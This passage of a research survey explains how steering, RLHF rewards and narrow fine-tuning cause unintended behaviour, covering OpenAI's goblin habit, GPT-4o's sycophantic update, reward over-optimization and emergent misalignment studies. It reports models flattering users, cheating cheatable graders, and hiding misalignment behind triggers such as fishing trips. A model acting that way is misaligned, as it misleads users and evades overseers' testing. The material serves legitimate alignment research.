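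| 9B, DiffMean | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 |

On the larger model, 14 of the 15 methods with a clear effect in English lost more relevance in other languages than in English, a pattern also seen on the smaller model. The tailored prompt lost very little relevance, but the fixed prompt lost much more. Good steering can work better than a careless prompt. On the larger model, A-PSR produced nearly as much of the target as the fixed prompt, with less than half the loss of relevance.

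SteerScope may understate what some steering methods can do. Its single-layer methods all steered at layer 20, which is 77% of the way up the smaller Gemma model and 48% of the way up the larger one. In Raj's four models, the best layers were between 35% and 70% of the way up. A single-layer version of A-PSR gained 0.78 points on the smaller Gemma model and 1.22 on the larger one, possibly because layer 20 is too late in the smaller model.

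Steering beats prompting in some comparisons. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) removes from each steering vector the directions along which other concepts also vary. On three models, this method beat prompting at producing truthful answers, personality traits and emotions. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 92 for truthful and informative answers, compared with 72 for prompting and 80 for the unsteered model. But the prompt was a short generic instruction, and the tests covered far fewer side effects than SteerScope does. Prompting still won at working arbitrary concepts into answers, which is close to SteerScope's task. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also notes that earlier comparisons favored prompting, especially for inserting concepts.

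Yang and colleagues still see a use for activation steering because its strength is adjustable. A prompt has no comparable setting, and an operator who cares most about the target can increase the steering strength to reach levels that a tailored prompt doesn't. Methods that train their vectors also had better trade-offs than those that simply compute them from examples, so there may be room for improvement.

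Wolf and colleagues argued in earlier work that a long enough hostile prompt can undo alignment in a model without steering. They later argued that strong enough steering can guarantee a good answer to any prompt for which good and bad answers separate cleanly. An attacker can still look for prompts where the answers don't separate cleanly.

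## How a reward changes behavior it was not meant for

Training with a reward, like activation steering, changes behaviors other than its target. In the simplest case, a short calculation predicts by how much.

### Reweighting answers by their reward

RLHF usually has two aims, which are to raise the average reward and to keep the model close to the one it started from. For a single prompt, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

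$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the trained model's probability, and $r(y)$ is the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's answers, and it is zero only if the probabilities have not changed. A larger multiplier $\beta$ gives the reward more influence relative to the KL divergence.

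To find the best $\pi$, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$, with a constant $\lambda$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$r(y)-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this is the only optimum. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to 1.

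Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are playful and contain a creature metaphor, 18% are playful without one, and 80% are plain. The operator gives every playful answer a reward of 1 and every plain answer 0, with a multiplier of 2:

| Answer | Before | Reward | Factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playful, with a creature | 2% | 1 | 7.39 | 6.5% |
| Playful, without a creature | 18% | 1 | 7.39 | 58.4% |
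| Plain | 80% | 0 | 1 | 35.1% |

The share of playful answers rises from 20% to 65%, as the operator intended. Creature metaphors also more than triple, although the reward was the same with or without them.

### The rate of change is a covariance

Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows some other behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Differentiating the average of $g$ under the reweighted probabilities gives

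$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[g]=\mathbb{E}_\beta[g\,r]-\mathbb{E}_\beta[g]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(g,r)$$

The covariance is positive if the behavior tends to appear in answers with above-average rewards. For creature metaphors it starts at 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.016, so a multiplier of 0.1 would raise their frequency by about 0.16 percentage points. The rate of increase peaks when half the answers are playful and then declines. However large the multiplier, creature metaphors can't exceed 10% of answers, because only 10% of playful answers contained them at the start.

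If a behavior is either present or absent in an answer, its covariance with reward equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between answers with and without it, where $p$ is the fraction of answers that show it. A behavior the model shows almost never or almost always therefore changes little at first.

An operator could estimate these covariances before training by scoring a sample of the original model's answers. But the estimate is reliable only for weak training, and Shapira and colleagues point out that stronger training can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that half of a model's answers correct a user's mistake and always score 1. The other half agree with the user and score 0 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise. The agreeing answers average only 0.5, so a multiplier of 0.2 reduces their share slightly, from 50% to 49%. With a multiplier of 1, the rare scores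 of 5 dominate and the share rises to 85%.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favor sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first reply. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. This tested selection rather than training, but an RLHF-trained version of the model was also more sycophantic than its predecessor.

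They also derive the smallest correction that stops a known side effect. In the creature example, subtracting about 0.61 from the reward of every answer with a creature metaphor would hold such answers at 2%, while playful answers would still reach 63%. The correction has little downside in this case, but the operator must know which behavior to penalize and detect it reliably. Training against a flawed detector could also teach the model to exploit the flaws.

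### How shared weights carry a change to other prompts

The calculation so far treats every prompt separately, as if training on one could not affect another. A real model uses the same weights for all of them. If a training step on prompt $x$ raises a score $z(x)$ inside the model, it moves the weights $\theta$ by $\eta\nabla_\theta z(x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The corresponding score on another prompt $x'$ then changes by about

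$$\Delta z(x')\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta z(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta z(x)$$

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a fuller version of this argument for token probabilities. Training on one prompt leaves a second prompt unaffected, to a first approximation, only if the gradients for the two prompts are at right angles. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even this protection may not last, because further training can bend the path of the weights toward directions that the first steps avoided.

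How far a behavior spreads depends on the prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small models on four behaviors, including mentioning goblins. They trained each behavior under 15 different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message, producing 120 trained models. When they taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned them in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. Behaviors learned under more distinctive prompts tended to spread less to other prompts.

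Before training, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the model's activations under each prompt were from its activations with no system prompt. The larger this distance, the less the behavior later spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They explain this with a default persona that influences the model's behavior under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared persona, while training under a distant prompt mostly changes behavior under that prompt.

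An intervention supports their account better than the correlation does. They first trained Qwen3-4B, when given a "playful mentor" prompt, to respond to ordinary web text as it would with no prompt. Then, under the same prompt, they taught it *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in a test or reward instead of doing the task. Without the first stage, the model reward hacked 18.5 percentage points more often under the training prompt than under others. Adding the first stage eliminated this gap. Earlier training on text that has nothing to do with a behavior can therefore affect how far that behavior spreads when the model learns it later.

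The researchers also limited the spread by penalizing changes in how the model answers without a system prompt. This cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% and left them at 61% under the training prompt. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning on coding problems with a grader that the model could cheat. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt, and the penalty reduced this to at most 0.2%. With the penalty, accuracy under the training prompt still rose from 38% to 44%, nearly as much as with ordinary training.

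A conventional KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy improved much less. Unlike a penalty for a named behavior, neither method requires the operator to know about the exploit in advance. But Zhao and colleagues tested the reinforcement learning version on only one small model, and it relies on the original model's default behavior being worth preserving.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) describes how a reward for a playful style led ChatGPT to begin filling its metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming until it saw a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

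The staff then noticed that mentions of creatures were concentrated in an optional personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

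The reward therefore favored creatures as well as playfulness. In the earlier example, if answers with a creature metaphor earn 1.5 instead of 1, they reach 16% at a multiplier of 2 and 94% at a multiplier of 10, well past the 10% limit. This extra reward helps explain why goblin references increased so much. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* reproduces an OpenAI chart in which goblin references under the Nerdy personality rose by 3,881.4%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Reweighting from a reward for playfulness alone could have caused this only if at most 2.5% of Nerdy's answers were playful to begin with, which is unlikely for a personality told to be playful.

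OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, so reweighting can't explain why goblins also appeared without it. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt as in samples with it. Shared weights would produce this kind of transfer. Among ChatGPT's users, however, the change varied by personality. Goblin references rose by 737.3% under Quirky and 452.9% under Cynical, but barely changed or fell slightly under Professional and Efficient, according to the chart that Northeastern Global News reproduces. The habit may have spread more easily to similar styles, or the instructions for the more serious personalities may have suppressed it.

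The third route is reusing a model's answers as training data. If a playful answer that mentions a goblin earns a high reward, a developer may include it in the fine-tuning data for the same model or the next one. That model then starts out mentioning goblins more often, even on prompts where the reward was never applied. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

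GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Reused data is a plausible cause, but the reward itself may also have played a part, because GPT-5.5 started training before the company found the source of the problem. The published evidence doesn't separate the reward's effect from the effects of shared weights and reused answers.

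OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The company also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to talk about goblins. Christoph Riedl, a professor at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies may discover such habits only months after training starts. In this case OpenAI could search for a conspicuous word, which it could not have done for a less distinctive change in tone.

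### Flattery in GPT-4o

A year earlier, a more serious side effect had reached ChatGPT's users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably added to the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more generally blamed too much attention to short-term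 feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The covariance rule shows how such tests can miss a problem. If a reward is a weighted sum of several signals, its covariance with a behavior is the same weighted sum of the signals' covariances with that behavior. OpenAI didn't publish its reward weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the original reward has a covariance of −0.020 with flattery, and each of three changes adds 0.008. The covariance is −0.012 with any one change and −0.004 with any two, so training still reduces flattery. With all three, it is +0.004, and training increases flattery.

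The combined update also looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

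Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems of personality or reliability block a release, even when the metrics were good. The tests would help detect one more side effect, and the second change would give weight to testers who notice a problem that no test measures. The trial's favorable result shows that more of the same feedback would not have helped, because users' approval was part of what had made the model sycophantic.

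### Rewards that omit something people value

The company could restore the old model because it noticed the loss quickly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about what happens if a system keeps optimizing a reward that leaves out something people care about.

In their model, the state of the world $s$ has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U(s)$ increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s)\le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also increases with each attribute. Every attribute has a lowest possible value. The reward covers fewer than $L$ attributes and increases with each one it covers.

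The theorem's main condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is *compact*, meaning that it is bounded and includes its edges. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, fully optimizing the reward eventually brings the person down to that level or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete reward of this kind and every method of optimizing it. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least one such reward.

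A sufficient condition for compactness is close to diminishing returns. An attribute's value per unit of resources must shrink toward zero as the attribute grows. Total value and total resource use must also each be the sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and the resources needed to increase an attribute must not become negligible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a recommender as their example. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their reward covers only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. If it continues until the reward is maximized, it ends at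 about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. Utility has then fallen to 14, and it stops falling only because diversity and well-being are assumed not to go below zero.

The theorem is about optimization that never stops, so it doesn't imply that every model trained on an incomplete reward ends up worse than before. RLHF with a fixed multiplier stops well short of the maximum reward. But the reward keeps rising after utility has begun to fall, so an operator who watches only the reward can't tell when to stop. Something the reward includes can also cause harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which a small reward for a step toward the goal keeps the system at that step forever.

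Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the system to hold constant every attribute the reward omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen reward is then a real gain, but a large and unknown set of attributes is hard to protect. The second is for people to update the reward regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement in small steps, as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Designers would still have to recognize which attributes matter most at each step.

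### Over-optimization and the alignment tax

Researchers have since measured how far an imperfect reward can be optimized before the results stop improving. In 2023, Gao and colleagues used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained others to imitate it. As they optimized a language model against an imitation, the stand-in's score first rose with the square root of the language model's KL divergence from its original version, then leveled off or fell, a pattern called reward over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

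Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to this law. They find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, the data can't support further gains, and more optimization risks making the answers worse. Data also helps slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 22%. The law fit their experiments closely, with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though a 70-billion-parameter model again took the place of people.

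*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a limit on KL divergence doesn't protect against errors in the reward when they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. A model can then earn a very high reward by making a few answers slightly more likely, with little change in its overall probabilities.

Another old worry is that training a model to be safe or helpful reduces its general ability, a loss known as the *alignment tax*. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on general tests before this training minus its score afterwards. Training may have suppressed the ability rather than erased it. To find out, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking whether careful prompting or a few worked examples bring it back.

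The alignment tax can differ greatly between tasks, even when a single overall figure is small. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers about company filings. In most pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis. Over eight training runs, accuracy at extracting facts from filings fell by an average of 0.55 percentage points, too little to matter by a standard set in advance. Accuracy at writing structured commands for software tools fell by 3.5 points. Accuracy at sorting questions into five categories, where the correct output was just a label, fell by 30 points.

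Yuan suspects that the sorting task suffered most because a bare label is so unlike a long analysis, but didn't test this directly. The extraction task may have held up partly because it involved many of the same companies and sections as the training pairs. Partway through training, extraction accuracy appeared to drop to 62% because the model had begun to write section names differently, such as "1" for "Item 1", and strict scoring marked these answers wrong. When the scoring accepted both forms, accuracy was 99%.

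## How narrow fine-tuning changes a model's general character

Narrow training sometimes adds a habit, such as mentioning goblins, that leaves most of a model's behavior unchanged, but it has also changed how a model behaves on almost any subject. In 2025, researchers trained a chatbot to write insecure code and found that it also became malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Others have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and several other kinds of data.

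### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for or been told about. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. Some of its answers praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about simple facts.

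A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded nonsense. The share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behavior, so 6% is the better guide to how broadly the model changed.

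As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on nearly the same insecure code, but this time the user asked for it, for example to teach a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so insecure code alone is not enough to cause it. It seems to matter whether the model was helping the user or acting against them.

Later work involving four of the original researchers weakened this control result. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, after training on the classroom version, also gave misaligned answers when the test prompt contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The innocent context in training had limited the misalignment to certain prompts but had not removed it.

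The effect is also less common than its fame suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. Insecure code made only two of them, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, more misaligned both times, and three others once. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were more susceptible overall.

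### Three explanations

The best-known explanation is that the model has changed character. Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, described it in a podcast interview with Qureshi (2026). A language model learns from human text to imitate many kinds of people, and chat training makes it play a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on sabotaged code then pushes it towards playing an assistant that would write such code. A generally malicious character is more familiar from the training text than one who is malicious about Python and kind about everything else, so the model is more likely to play the former.

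Bayes' rule expresses the argument. For training data $D$,

$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid D)}{P(\text{narrow}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{broad})}{P(D\mid\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}$$

Suppose the broadly malicious character starts out 100 times as probable as the narrowly malicious one. Both would write the insecure code equally often, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the broad character is still 100 times as probable after training. In the classroom version, an honest assistant would write the same code, so the data are little evidence against the honest character. Gradient descent doesn't literally perform this calculation, and Evans said nobody has a full explanation yet.

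Several results support the idea that such characters, or *personas*, exist inside models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a "toxic persona" feature in a model's activations. Strengthening it increased misalignment, and weakening it reduced misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered single features in open models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also used this method to return misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. Evans also described a model trained on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes, such as a favorite composer. Together the facts fit Adolf Hitler, and the model gave its name as Hitler and expressed his politics.

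A second explanation is that the broad change is a by-product of optimization, because the weights that fine-tuning changes for the narrow task also affect other behavior. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes an argument that the result should be general misalignment in particular because the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower training error than the narrow one. The optimization explanation overlaps with the persona account, and the two differ mainly on whether the narrow task was already linked to the rest of the model's behavior before fine-tuning began.

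The third explanation is that some of the apparent malice is incompetence. A model that has forgotten some medicine gives dangerous medical advice, whatever its character. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, separated malice from incompetence by training small models either on answers written in an evil character or on answers that were merely wrong. The evil answers made the models malicious but barely changed their scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. The wrong answers lowered the scores and produced almost no malice. So a model can become misaligned without losing ability. But the evil answers showed malice directly, so the experiment is weaker evidence about data like the insecure code, where the malice is only implied.

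### Removing a persona during training

If the persona account is right, researchers should be able to find the persona before any bad training and prevent misalignment by blocking it. Nadaf (2026) tried this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

Nadaf compared activations from paired runs, as in building a steering vector. In each pair, the model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. For each of four topics, Nadaf kept the four main directions in which the activations differed. These directions span a *subspace* of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The subspaces for the four topics overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, so the model represents recklessness about code and recklessness about sport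 similarly.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations at every step. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the activations $h$ become

$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h$$

which deletes the part of $h$ inside the subspace and leaves the rest. A separate experiment applied the same formula to the gradients, so that the weights could not change along those directions. In a third, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of a model that had received no bad training.

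| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with nothing removed, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Removed from gradients during training | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |
| Added to the untouched model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4% | none with a random vector added |

The persona account predicts the results in the first and third rows. Misalignment also rose with the amount added, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent.

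The second row is less of a contradiction than it looks. Blocking the gradient stops a layer from learning new ways to write into the subspace, but its existing weights already write into it, and training can make them write more by changing the layer's inputs from earlier layers. The two experiments also trained different sets of weights, so they didn't test exactly the same operation.

A more serious problem is that removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behavior. The share of answers in the training domain that showed the trained bad behavior fell from 90% to zero. A model that can't learn to give bad advice on one subject naturally won't give it on others. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether the subspace carries misalignment in particular or the general ability to play a bad character. Removal therefore doesn't yet help an operator who wants the narrow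 behavior without the broad one. Adding the subspace is open to a similar objection, because a vector made from reckless and careful speakers is expected to make answers reckless.

The timing of the removal also mattered. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model first and removed the subspace only while the model was answering questions, misalignment fell by just 36%. Apparently the model had by then developed other ways of producing the behavior, or removing the subspace at that stage was a weaker intervention.

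Other measurements in the same study favor the by-product account. Nadaf calculated how much the first training step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised it more than the classroom version of the same code, as the persona account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. For steps of the same size, ordinary friendly chat raised it more than insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the classroom version 4.5% to 8.0%, so the classroom version, which was the original control, did not work as a control in this model. The study covers only one model, which has 14 billion parameters.

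### Misalignment depends on the prompt

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the change in a model's character faded with distance from the training data, whereas a complete change ought to show up everywhere. They took 822 real user prompts and measured, in the original model's activations, how far each lay from the center of the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts drew the most malicious answers. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so a forecast for a single prompt would be less accurate.

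Putting the same content into code instead of requests for advice reduced misalignment by about half on average. Different datasets also did not always produce the same internal change. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing a direction taken from an insecure-code model raised them to 15.3%.

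Li and colleagues conclude that the idea of an evil persona is misleading. As further evidence, they note that models prompted to be evil generally show no such decline with distance, although one of their four models did. Their data are hard to reconcile with a single persona that takes over completely, but fit better with one that appears more readily when a prompt resembles the training data, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results.

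Training experiments suggest the same mixture of causes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's activations on test prompts before fine-tuning to predict its alignment scores afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between prompts. The original model therefore influences where misalignment will appear, but so does the new data. When the study trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. A persona does not explain the effect of the upvoted answers very well. A likelier cause is that any further training on a narrow subject erodes some of what the model learned in its safety training.

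### Keeping the change narrow

An operator may have a good reason to train a narrow behavior and want it to stay narrow. Training less intensively is the obvious thing to try. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, show why this has limits. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, with many different settings, and measured how often the behavior appeared in that domain, $p_{\text{in}}$, and in another, $p_{\text{out}}$. For each pair of domains, nearly all the results lay close to one line:

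$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into the matching position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The learning rate, training length and common methods of restraining the weights mostly moved a model along the line, reducing the spread by teaching less of the target behavior.

Training only some of the layers did change the line. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated just the last three layers, the slope $\beta$ for unsafe behavior fell. In the largest model the median drop was 0.28, while the standard restraints never shifted it by more than 0.13. This example assumes an $\alpha$ of −1:

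| Unsafe answers in the training domain | Elsewhere, slope 0.6 | Elsewhere, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% |
| 90% | 41% | 31% |
| 98% | 59% | 43% |

The lower slope helps, but the behavior still spreads. The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy, which appeared in new domains about as often as in the training domain.

The table also suggests why stopping training early can be worthwhile. At the higher slope, an eight-point rise in the training domain, from 90% to 98%, comes with an 18-point rise elsewhere. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that misalignment came late. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task just before misalignment became detectable. Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell for one model on one dataset, and found no schedule that gave clearly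 better alignment at an equal or lower training error. The two results are compatible, because the training error can keep falling after a model has nearly mastered the task.

Stopping fine-tuning early may also leave some of the change in a model's general character in place. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a version trained on secure code, but the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

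Diluting the harmful data with ordinary data has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the same questions came with an instruction to fill in a Python template, as in the coding data, the rate rose to 25%. It was still 22% for a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The model sometimes answered maliciously when a user was bored on a fishing trip, but answered normally when the user was bored on a road trip. Further training on 10,000 good conversations did not reliably remove the misalignment from the insecure-code models either.

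The mixtures reduced misalignment, even with the trigger present. But they also made the remaining misalignment hard to find, because a tester would have to think to mention fishing trips in a prompt.

### One rate can hide different changes

Most of these studies report a single misalignment rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. They excluded test items from the training domain, so a model trained on bad medical advice was not scored as more misaligned for giving more of it. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed, so the test prompts are unlikely to have caused the bad behavior.

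The misalignment rate on the original eight questions was a good measure of the total change, with a correlation of 0.84 to the average shift over the eight behaviors. But it did not reliably show which behaviors had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 in at least one behavior, on a scale where 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions, yet the fine-tuning shifted discrimination by 0.18.

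Susceptibility ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to almost nothing for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The apparent conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein may reflect the sizes tested, since none of these models has more than 70 billion parameters and the consistent cases in their study all had more than 200 billion. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, which may account for part of its score. Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much but was only moderately misaligned, so loss of ability can't fully explain the results, although Domingues and colleagues don't rule it out as a contributor. They trained each combination only once, and because the effect comes and goes between runs, repeating the training could give different scores.

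Small details of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found that a handful of good examples realigned a misaligned model almost at once and seemed to stop further bad training from misaligning it again. Much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After removing that difference, they could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly.

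### Training one kind of good behavior

If bad behavior spreads from a narrow dataset, good behavior might too. A team at OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They wrote descriptions of 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model turned these into realistic conversations in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, each with its own grading criteria. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier really exists, and a good answer plainly withdraws the claim.

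These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. The researchers also trained a baseline model on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computation. On held-out tests of the traits, the baseline scored 0.41 and the model trained with the conversations scored 0.61. The researchers then ran 53 other evaluations of alignment, safety and health that were unrelated to how they built the dataset.

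The trained model did better on 44 of the 53, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the regressions were statistically significant. The gains included less deception, less cheating on coding tasks and better answers to medical questions.

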